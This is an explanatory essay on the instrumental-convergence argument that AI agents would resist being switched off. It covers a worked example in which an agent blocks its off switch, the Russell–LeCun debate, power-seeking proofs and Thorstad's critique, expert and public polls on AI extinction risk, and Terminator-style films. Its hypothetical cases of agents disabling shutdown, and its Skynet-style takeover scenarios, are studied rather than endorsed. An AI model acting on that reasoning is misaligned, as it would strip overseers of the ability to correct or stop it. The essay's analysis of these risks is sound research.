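1. An agent has a goal and chooses whatever action it expects to serve that goal best.
2. The goal lies in the future, and the agent is more likely to achieve it if it is still running.
3. The agent can foresee that someone might stop it.
4. It has some way of making this less likely.
5. By the agent's own measure, using it gains more than it costs.

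If all five conditions hold, the agent will act to stay on. None of them depends on what the agent's goal is, so agents with very different goals could do the same thing.

The argument doesn't depend on feelings either. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent has to struggle against. He points out that people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, a chess program protects its king without fear. The premises don't require consciousness, since a program can compare two options without being aware of anything. Nor do they require malice, since an agent that blocks its off switch may have nothing against the person reaching for it. Zador and LeCun's charge of projecting animal instincts onto machines therefore doesn't apply to this argument.

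It is less obvious that advanced AI systems will choose their actions by how well they serve a goal. Omohundro defends this premise with an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. A system that can rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies, and Omohundro thinks it would end up maximising a consistent measure of value. Bostrom is more cautious, noting that an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and that removing them takes effort.

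### A small example

Suppose an agent gets 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off first. If it leaves the off switch alone, its expected value is 0.8 × 1 = 0.80. If it blocks the switch, it removes that risk but loses 0.05 in time and effort, so its expected value is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. An agent that maximises expected value will therefore block the switch, whether the task is delivering coffee, winning at chess or curing a patient. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) makes this comparison in words, using a chess robot. A future in which the robot is unplugged has very low utility for it, so maximising expected utility gives it the subgoal of staying plugged in.

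Blocking is the better choice whenever the value lost by blocking is less than the chance of being stopped multiplied by the value of finishing, which is 0.20 in this example. Small changes to the example can reverse the result.

| Case | Leaves the switch alone | Blocks the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Blocking costs 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Stopping when asked is worth 0.9 to the agent | 0.98 | 0.95 |
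| The agent believes people will stop it only to prevent harm worth −1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The simplest change is for designers to make the switch hard to reach or for people to punish tampering. This works only while the agent cannot find a method that takes less effort or avoids the punishment.

Giving the agent a goal that includes deferring to people is more promising, but the designer has to set the value of deferring correctly. With these numbers, stopping when asked must be worth more than 0.75 to the agent, or it will still block the switch. If stopping is worth more than 1, the agent would rather be stopped than finish, and has a reason to provoke people into stopping it. The safe range narrows as the agent loses less by blocking the switch, and if it loses nothing, the range shrinks to the single value 1.

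The computer scientist Stuart Russell favours building machines that are uncertain about what people want, and the last row of the table is a simple version of this idea. Such a machine can treat a person reaching for the off switch as information. If people stop it only when its plan would do harm, blocking the switch means carrying out the harmful plan in 20% of cases, so the machine does better by leaving the switch alone. But this depends on the machine believing that people know when to stop it.

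The result also disappears if the agent never considers its own shutdown. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes this objection to Omohundro's chess robot. A chess program searches only through chess positions, and its goal has no meaning outside them. More computing power cannot make it plan to protect its power supply, because no sequence of chess moves does that. The objection is correct about chess programs and applies to a lot of other existing software. The reply in *Fetch the coffee*, a forum post, is that the worry is about general planners, which work out for themselves how to get the coffee, and that nobody is seriously worried about a robot with a hard-coded routine for fetching it. An agent that works by running commands on a computer may well be able to represent the program that runs it, and therefore the possibility that someone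 will end that program.

### Would anyone leave out the brakes?

Russell and LeCun argued about this publicly in September 2019, beneath a Facebook post in which LeCun shared the essay he had written with Zador. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Russell describes a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best solution is to press the button, which involves "No hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions". Russell says this holds however small the chance of being switched off. That is true in his toy problem because pressing the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward. In the example above, where blocking reduces the reward by 0.05, a 3% chance of being stopped would not be worth preventing.

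LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people are clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He said a car without brakes would kill people, but he saw no reason anyone would leave out the brakes. If a safeguard failed, he said, people could add new terms to the machine's objective or build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. He added that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. Zador argued that killing people to protect a coffee delivery is risky, since they may retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is among the things he is trying to avoid.

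Most of LeCun's points accept Russell's logic but deny that people would build such a machine. That is closer to Omohundro's position than it sounds, because Omohundro defined his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". LeCun and Omohundro disagree about whether people can be relied on to counteract those drives. Russell's counterexample came from LeCun's employer, Facebook. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, Russell asked why. Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people, which LeCun had said nobody would be stupid enough to do. Facebook did change the objective, as LeCun said people would, but it could do so because its software had no way to resist. By Bostrom's argument, a capable planner would have a reason to keep its current goals.

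LeCun's point about the delivered coffee is right for a robot that can be certain it has finished. Bostrom describes a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to check that there are 32, as long as no other action would serve its goal better and checking has no downside.

Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, summarized both sides. He thought it was unclear whether people could give machines the right values, but reasonable to hope so. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not. If he is right, the three disagree partly about how much risk is acceptable.

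The researcher Alex Turner was trying to prove a version of instrumental convergence that same summer and wished he had finished in time. Writing as TurnTrout, in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he calls the debate "really, really confused". He thinks both sides should have estimated how likely an AI is to seek power, given what people know about the objectives it might have. He also argues, against LeCun and Zador's essay, that although evolution gives animals a survival instinct, it doesn't follow that something that never evolved will have no tendency to survive.

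### What the argument has to assume about the machine

Some defenders of instrumental convergence think it isn't a claim about the psychology of AI, because the danger would come from the task, whoever attempted it. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), asks people to imagine all the plans that would achieve something extremely ambitious, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer. If someone picked one of these plans at random, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everybody.

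Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject, disagrees. In a later essay, he imagines standing in a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to bananas and the other to apples. The doors make it impossible to have both, but which fruit he goes for depends on him. In the same way, the world may make safe plans rarer or less likely to succeed than dangerous ones, but whether an AI accepts a lower chance of success for the sake of safety depends on how it chooses. Even Bensinger's random draw is an assumption about how AIs select plans, since an AI that is averse to lying would draw from a different set than one that hates people.

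The small example supports Turner here. The original agent and the agent that values stopping when asked are in the same world, with the same switch and the same 20% risk, but only the original agent blocks the switch.

Turner says he isn't arguing that advanced AI will be safe. He suggests that Bensinger's side could still make the weaker claim that training a system hard for success will tend to produce one that picks dangerous plans, partly because there are so many of them. This seems the right form for the argument because it makes the danger depend on what training does to AI systems, which researchers can study but can't settle in advance from a film or a theorem.

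### From staying on to taking over

The objections so far concern whether an AI would resist being switched off. The philosopher David Thorstad focuses more on the next step, from an AI that finds power useful to one that permanently disempowers humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power. The third, which the case for existential risk needs, is that they are likely to pursue it so far that success would be a catastrophe for humanity.

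Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals. He wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people who want money or influence want to rule the world. Anyone predicting a catastrophe therefore has to show that an AI would care so little about the consequences that it would be willing to disempower humanity to achieve its goals.

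A defender could reply that Thorstad's argument depends entirely on his scruples, and that nobody knows whether an AI will have any. Without scruples, Omohundro's chess robot would rob the bank. The usual reason to expect an AI without scruples is that training goes wrong, and Thorstad discusses some examples. One AI agent, rewarded for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began to collect keys and ignore the chests.

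Thorstad thinks such failures are typical of very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. Using a scenario of Russell's, he told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can identify what people would object to, but much weaker evidence of what a system would do when pursuing a goal with real tools. Tests in which models face an actual threat of shutdown are more relevant than a hypothetical question in a chat.

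Thorstad also examines the proof that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the value of the best course of action starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which they subtract because power concerns only the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. A state has power if an agent in it could expect to do well whatever its goal turned out to be. They prove that if one state offers all the options of another and more, it has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Shutdown offers only one option, staying shut down, so its power is usually low.

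Suppose, in a simplified version of the counting argument, that an agent can settle permanently in any of ten rooms or in shutdown, and that each of these eleven outcomes gets a different reward at random. Shutdown gets the highest reward in one out of eleven cases, so ten out of eleven possible agents would rather stay on.

In one objection, Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and there are still ten rooms, then by the same count 100 out of 110 agents, or about 91%, would choose to go there. If this result is believable, the danger is easy to fix. If it isn't, presumably because a clever agent would see that all hundred states are much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict what agents do. Thorstad has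 considerable sympathy with the second answer.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffling rewards can show much about real agents. He gives the example that he could help an old lady across the street, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her. Three of the four options are crimes, but he isn't 75% likely to commit one, because he didn't get his values at random from his upbringing. An AI doesn't get its values at random from training either. Turner has himself moved away from part of his original argument, and now calls it a misconception to treat the reward in training as the goal an AI ends up with.

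Thorstad's objections are strong against anyone who treats the proof as a forecast. They are weaker against the five premises about the off switch, which concern a particular agent and involve no counting. Staying on is usually worth some effort to an agent that plans ahead and has no goal that favours deferring to people. To conclude from this that humans will lose control, defenders need evidence about the values that training produces.

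The two sides also disagree about how strong the argument for concern must be. Thorstad thinks that a claim this strong, which now influences governments, needs a correspondingly strong argument. Russell set a much lower standard in 2014. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) quotes him as saying that nobody needs a proof that AI will end the human race, "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". Someone could accept everything in Thorstad's paper and still think that the argument for concern meets Russell's standard.

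### What AI experts believe

AI researchers are divided too, and many of them barely know the argument. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and got 111 responses. Among respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 21% knew it well or fairly well.

Of those surveyed, 37% agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives", 35% agreed that people can always turn AIs off if they behave badly, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs. The wording of the last statement doesn't quite match the argument, in which self-preservation follows from a goal and a plan, so some may have agreed because they expect something more like an instinct.

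AI safety researchers were far more doubtful than the other experts that people can always turn AIs off. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average rating of that claim was 1.29, compared with 2.71 for people in industry and 2.93 for academics. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study. The response rate was about 10%, so the percentages are a rough guide to what experts thought at the time.

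Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Among respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. Field also gave each respondent a short text to read, in some cases a passage by Russell on the dangers of misaligned AI, and then asked for their opinions again. Their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that experts doubt the danger only because nobody has explained it to them.

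When Field asked experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one named the idea that AIs will "develop their own consciousness and try to eliminate humans like many movies". Another named the belief that "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly".

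## The view that films point at the wrong danger

A person can think AI is very dangerous and still object to how films depict it. In films, the machine has a body and hates people, its revolt is obvious, and people usually win.

Someone who learned about AI from such films might wrongly conclude that a machine is safe if it is polite or has no body, that any rebellion would be obvious, and that brave people could defeat it with guns. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) quote Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who showed similar confidence in 2016 when asked about AI causing human extinction. He replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?", and suggested that they would then turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, because a system far cleverer than people could manipulate them. By 2023 Schmidt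 thought AI did pose an existential risk, though mainly through malicious use.

Schmidt didn't mention a film, and critics who list these bad conclusions rarely offer evidence that films cause them. The critics also disagree about the real danger. One camp fears very capable machines that are indifferent to people, and the other fears the companies and governments that use AI now.

### Machines without malice

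The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, belongs to the first camp. In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the institute identifies three misconceptions in the typical news story about a robot uprising, about consciousness, evil and robots. The danger it describes, like the one in the off-switch argument, requires neither consciousness nor malice. It doesn't require robots either, because a superintelligent system with an internet connection could make money on the markets and get people to do its physical work by paying or tricking them.

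Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, also argues that the risk comes from indifference, and describes a problem the films cause for people who worry about AI. Critics of the idea that machines will outstrip human intelligence often attack film plots instead, and some have even attributed those plots to writers who had taken pains to reject them.

The press has reinforced the films' image of AI. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accuses CNET and the BBC of covering an open letter on AI without interviewing anyone behind it. Drezner is more forgiving in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*,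 because new technology has so rarely threatened to end the world that people have few real cases to compare AI with, and because experts draw on fiction too. The investor Ian Hogarth, warning about AI in the *Financial Times*, referred to *Jurassic Park* as well as to risky research on viruses.

Javorsky also says that real AI systems "have no malevolence, no human intent to them whatsoever". The first camp doesn't need such a strong claim, because even if some systems were malicious, the others could still be dangerous.

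### The distraction argument

The second camp thinks films draw attention to the machine and away from the people who own it. In *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?*, Ingram compares Skynet with the prospect of the American government using AI for mass surveillance and self-piloting armed drones. Both are forms of misuse that don't require a machine to disobey. Others in this camp worry most about misinformation, biased software and the loss of privacy.

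Many of them go on to argue that talk of extinction makes these problems harder to solve. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this distraction argument from a *Nature* editorial, a blog post by Thorstad and the remarks of critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. It has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
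- Technology executives come to dominate debates on policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write laws for future systems.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from dealing with the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of this. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investment and caused worry at the same time. Executives had influence over policy before anyone discussed extinction, and tobacco and energy executives used theirs to play down risks. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The amount of attention people give to risks isn't fixed either, so concern about one risk may increase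 concern about others.

These replies show that the argument lacks evidence, but they don't show that it is wrong. Politicians who passed laws on deepfakes might have passed more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, because work such as removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. Their evidence also concerns politicians and companies more than ordinary readers. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested the claim experimentally on ordinary readers.

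The danger of extinction could be real even if talking about it distracts people from other problems. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the subject draws attention away from more important things, and she also calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". The argument depends mostly on that second judgement, because someone who put the chance at 10% could accept all four effects and still think that extinction deserves more attention than it gets.

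The two camps sometimes hold similar views. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini places extinction on the same spectrum as mass unemployment, but further along, at a point people reach if models keep improving. According to a reader quoted by the blogger skluug, James Cameron, who made the first two *Terminator* films, worries about deepfakes and the loss of privacy, and thinks a real Skynet would use them to bring down humanity.

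### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

People who fear extinction from AI also disagree about whether to use the most famous film on the subject. In March 2021 Matthew Yglesias, a host of the podcast *The Weeds*, asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the threat in *Terminator 2* was real. Piper thought such films had harmed work on AI risk, because anyone who pictures robots with guns that hate humanity will find the subject ridiculous. She preferred to compare AI to the cigarette company Philip Morris, presumably because a company can do enormous harm to people without hating them.

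skluug answered in 2022 that the films contain no such loathing. Skynet attacks because it takes people to be a danger to it, which skluug regards as a case of instrumental convergence. Yglesias, in *The case for Terminator analogies*, agreed, but he separated Skynet from the androids. Most people remember Arnold Schwarzenegger with a shotgun, whereas the part that resembles AI risk is a nuclear war that Skynet starts offscreen.

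A short speech in each film explains why Skynet starts the war. The table compares both speeches with the five premises of the argument about the off switch.

| Premise | *The Terminator* | *Terminator 2* |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts to serve a goal | It runs America's defences, but its goal is unstated | The same |
| It needs to keep running to reach the goal | Not mentioned | Implied |
| It can foresee that someone might stop it | It sees everyone as a threat | Its operators are already trying to stop it |
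| It has a way to prevent this | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons |
| Prevention gains more than it costs | Not discussed | A Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America, but the costs go unmentioned |

Skluug is right about hatred. Eden calls Skynet malevolent, but neither speech mentions spite. *Terminator 2* fits the argument better than the first film because its Skynet is responding to an attempt to shut it down.

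Skynet's story matches the technical argument less closely in other respects. Yglesias fills in the missing goal by supposing that Skynet had instructions to eliminate threats, which is a sensible reading, but the speeches don't mention any. The second film adds that Skynet becomes self-aware, which the technical argument doesn't require. Skynet also goes straight from defending itself to exterminating everyone, and Thorstad's main objection to the technical argument is that this step needs a separate justification.

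The last premise fits worst, because a nuclear war would destroy much of what a computer network runs on. Swoboda and colleagues quote Blake Richards and other critics, who think a superintelligence would protect people because it would depend on them for energy and computer chips. Their argument is weaker once machines can run the economy by themselves, but a careful planner in Skynet's position would still have had reason to wait until then.

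In a follow-up post, skluug admits that the first one ignored the most misleading thing about the films, the prominence of the robots. One reader, Andre, had objected that the danger comes from intelligence itself and that people would lose to a misaligned superintelligence almost at once, with no robot war. Another complained that the films spend hours on people winning physical fights with machines and only minutes on the problem of controlling AI. This is a better objection than Piper's because it doesn't depend on misremembering the plot. A viewer who understood Skynet's motive could still expect a war that people have a chance of winning.

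In reply, skluug accepts that humanoid robots are an unlikely way for an AI to take over, but thinks every specific route is unlikely and that this one is at least easy to picture. A comparison with Philip Morris might give listeners no picture at all. One reader offered a more realistic scenario, in which tiny undetectable drones poison everyone at the same moment. This avoids the robot war, but listeners can still easily get stuck on whether such drones are possible.

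The rest of the disagreement is about audiences. A reader called Mauricio warned that engineers and policy staff, who are often sceptical already, might assume the speaker got the worry from a film. skluug was thinking of the general public, whose support would matter if making AI safe required government funding on the scale of the Apollo programme. When Aryeh Englander tried explaining AI risk to people, he found that *The Terminator* made the danger feel more real to them. He also admitted that he had repeated many of the standard complaints about Skynet before he had seen *Terminator 2*.

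Yglesias also favors using the films because they annoy AI researchers who dismiss the danger, which he thinks suggests that the films work on the public. But the researchers might just be annoyed because they think the films are false. One of skluug's readers proposed testing different messages on the public, which would be more informative than anyone's impressions. The comparison to Skynet describes fairly accurately why an AI might turn on people, but it is misleading about what would happen next.

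### Terminators at the Pentagon

Yglesias thinks the films are also right about politics. In *Terminator 2* the heroes destroy the research that would have produced Skynet, but in *Terminator 3* it turns out they only delayed Skynet. He thinks sabotage or a national ban would fail in much the same way in reality, because America, Russia and China each fear falling behind.

In *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, Reynolds (2023) worries that talking about Terminators worsens the military rivalry over AI. He cites two senior American officials. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the country's second-highest military officer, used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" for the problem of knowing what is in the mind of an armed, intelligent machine. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, asked how America should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines make faster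 decisions, even bad ones. Reynolds thinks such language suggests that the way to be safe is to build the machines first. He also thinks it hides less dramatic uses of AI, such as processing data to help choose targets, which the company Palantir says its software does in Ukraine.

The quotations show how officials explain a problem, but not that a film gave them the idea or changed a decision. Work's question about speed would have been just as serious if he had said "autonomous weapons". By contrast, General John Shanahan, another of Reynolds's examples, saw the association with fiction as an obstacle to taking AI seriously. He told Congress that people who hadn't tried AI for themselves regarded it as science fiction, and that the military had to convince them it was real.

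### Two films at Camp David

In two well-known stories, a film is supposed to have influenced a president's policy on computers. The first concerns *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war while thinking he is playing a game. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983. Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory*. Four days later, at a White House meeting about nuclear missiles, Reagan recounted the plot and asked General John Vessey, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told Reagan the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months of studies and meetings led to a presidential directive on computer security.

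The Loop's *‘WarGames’ and cybersecurity’s debt to a hollywood hack* (2016) quotes a *New York Times* article that credits the film with direct influence on policy. The evidence is unusually good for a story of this kind. It comes from interviews with participants and records in the Reagan Library, and it includes a specific question, a named official who answered it and a document that followed.

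But Kaplan points out that the question was already as old as the internet when the film raised it. In 1967, Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned that a skilled person could break into a shared computer network. Ware later advised the *WarGames* screenwriters and told them that officers at the real command centre left a connection open so that they could work from home. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston says that a Hollywood film raised the problem more effectively than years of warnings to the Defense Department. If he is right, the film mainly brought an expert's warning to the president's attention.

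The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) addresses only one of the dangers in *WarGames*, the human intruder. It covers interception and "unauthorized electronic access" by foreign states, terrorists and criminals, and continues some of the work begun under the directive it replaced. The film is also about a military computer that cannot tell a game from a war, a danger the directive's published text doesn't mention. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, says its message was to keep people involved in decisions about nuclear weapons.

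Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, denies that films influenced Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons and says Reagan had formed his views long before. Weinberg's loyalty to Reagan may have influenced this account. Films could affect Reagan's mood. Reagan (1983), in *Diary Entry*, writes that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, "left me greatly depressed". We can't tell from either account what Reagan would have done if he had seen neither film. An anecdote can establish that an official watched a film and asked about it, but to judge whether this changed a policy, it helps to look at what officials were already doing.

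By that test, the second story is much weaker. Joe Biden signed a long executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and the same day Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report on how it came about. Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed, who led the creation of the order according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't been worried before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

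Reed didn't say the film led to the order, and the same report describes many other influences. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. He had discussed AI at two cabinet meetings, and the White House had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. The reporters attribute his interest in labelling AI-generated material to fake images and sounds. The order required leading developers to share their safety test results, but it also dealt with consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, which have little to do with the Entity.

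The story grew as other outlets repeated it. Two days later, Fortune reported that the Entity "helped inspire" the order. The A.V. Club ran the headline *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*. The American Family Association's *Biden's AI policy is based on a movie* (2023) quotes a critic who thinks leaders are "just chasing the shiny object" in films like this one. But Biden had already told civil society groups, "This is important. Take as long as you need," at a meeting about AI in San Francisco in June 2023, several weeks before the film opened.

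## How many people fear rogue AI, and how much it weighs with them

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 64% thought the pace too fast and 8% too slow. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

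These answers don't show how many people fear a rogue machine. Someone who expects AI to take his job also has a reason to say that it is moving too fast, and "human control" could mean keeping a computer away from nuclear missiles or having a doctor check an AI's diagnosis. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main concern is jobs, including his own. He pictures self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. But he also brings up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and says that people relate to it. Many Americans likewise seem to fear something like what happens in the film but worry more about other things.

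### Polls that name extinction

Polls that ask directly about the end of humanity get widely varying results. The highest recent figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, in which 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, also from September, about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 17% of respondents to that poll were "almost certain" and 22% saw a very small risk or none.

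The online magazine The Argument got much lower figures when it surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues.

Opinion may have shifted over the summer, since people in the AI industry issued a run of public warnings in September. But the polling company YouGov got results nearly as far apart within ten weeks of each other in 2025. In August, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 16% picked "Robots / artificial intelligence". In October, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults how likely several predictions were to come true at some point in the future, and 53% said it was very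 or somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity".

YouGov has also repeatedly asked since 2023 how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The most recent full results are in YouGov's *AI* (2026), which surveyed 1,099 adults between 31 March and 2 April and found that 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.

| What the pollsters measured | Source and date of poll | Share |
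|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| Belief in at least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, in Landymore, September 2026 | about two thirds |
| Belief that AI is likely to destroy humanity at some point | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
| Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 45% |
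| Belief that human extinction from AI is likely | The Argument, in Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Choice of AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| Choice of AI as one of two top political issues | The Argument, in Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% |

### Why the figures differ so much

One person can count as afraid in some of these polls and unafraid in others without changing her mind. Suppose she puts the chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity at 20%. She is surely concerned that it could "potentially" threaten human survival, and she might well call 20% a moderate chance. But she would not call extinction likely, because she thinks it will probably not happen. Given a list of causes and three choices, she may pick nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic because she considers them more probable. When a pollster asks about political issues, she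 names the cost of living and health care.

Questions about concern produce high figures because people can be concerned about something they think is improbable. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned, given what is at stake. Quinnipiac's wording also covers less severe outcomes than YouGov's, since a system that "could potentially threaten" survival need not end it, while YouGov asked about AI that "will cause" the end of the human race.

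Answers to questions about probability depend on the threshold the pollster sets and the time period the question covers. The Yahoo/YouGov question had no time limit, so a respondent who expects disaster in 500 years could call it likely and still see no reason to worry about it now.

When a poll uses a list, people have to choose between AI and other dangers. In YouGov's August poll, AI came fifth, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). A list can also distort comparisons between groups. AI was chosen by 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats, but this may not mean that Republicans feared it more, because 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. An open question is an even stricter test, because people have to think of AI for themselves.

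The 6% in The Argument's poll measures how people prioritize AI against the other issues they want politicians to deal with. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't rank AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who did both. So most of the 6% didn't think extinction was likely, and presumably prioritized AI for another reason, such as jobs.

The title of Jain's article overstates the result by saying that these voters "don't care". They were allowed to name only two issues, and a voter's third concern can still matter to her. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares it to abortion in America, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022. This is a plausible forecast, but Jain himself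 says that anyone who claims to know the political implications is lying.

Voters do want action when asked. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarises a Reuters/Ipsos poll from October in which most voters wanted new regulations. Wording affects these answers too. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. Some people who back a pause would probably choose a slowdown if the poll offered one.

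### How firm the beliefs are

Some answers in the Yahoo/YouGov poll are hard to reconcile. Respondents rated five predictions about AI, and each of the five predictions seemed likely to a majority. For example, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore". The two figures total 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both predictions likely.

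Perhaps they agreed with the first half of the first prediction and paid less attention to the second. YouGov got a very different result in spring 2026 with a more neutral question, which asked how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people. Only 27% thought it unlikely. Some respondents may tend to answer "likely" to any prediction. If so, the 53% who expect AI to destroy humanity include people who had hardly thought about it before they saw the question.

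The Yahoo/YouGov results also include no "not sure" answers. In YouGov's question about the end of the human race, 18% of respondents were not sure. Excluding them raises the share who are concerned from 45% to about 54% (45 out of the remaining 83), almost the same as the Yahoo/YouGov figure. The two questions measure different things, so the match may be a coincidence, but much of the gap between the original results could come from how each poll treated people without an opinion.

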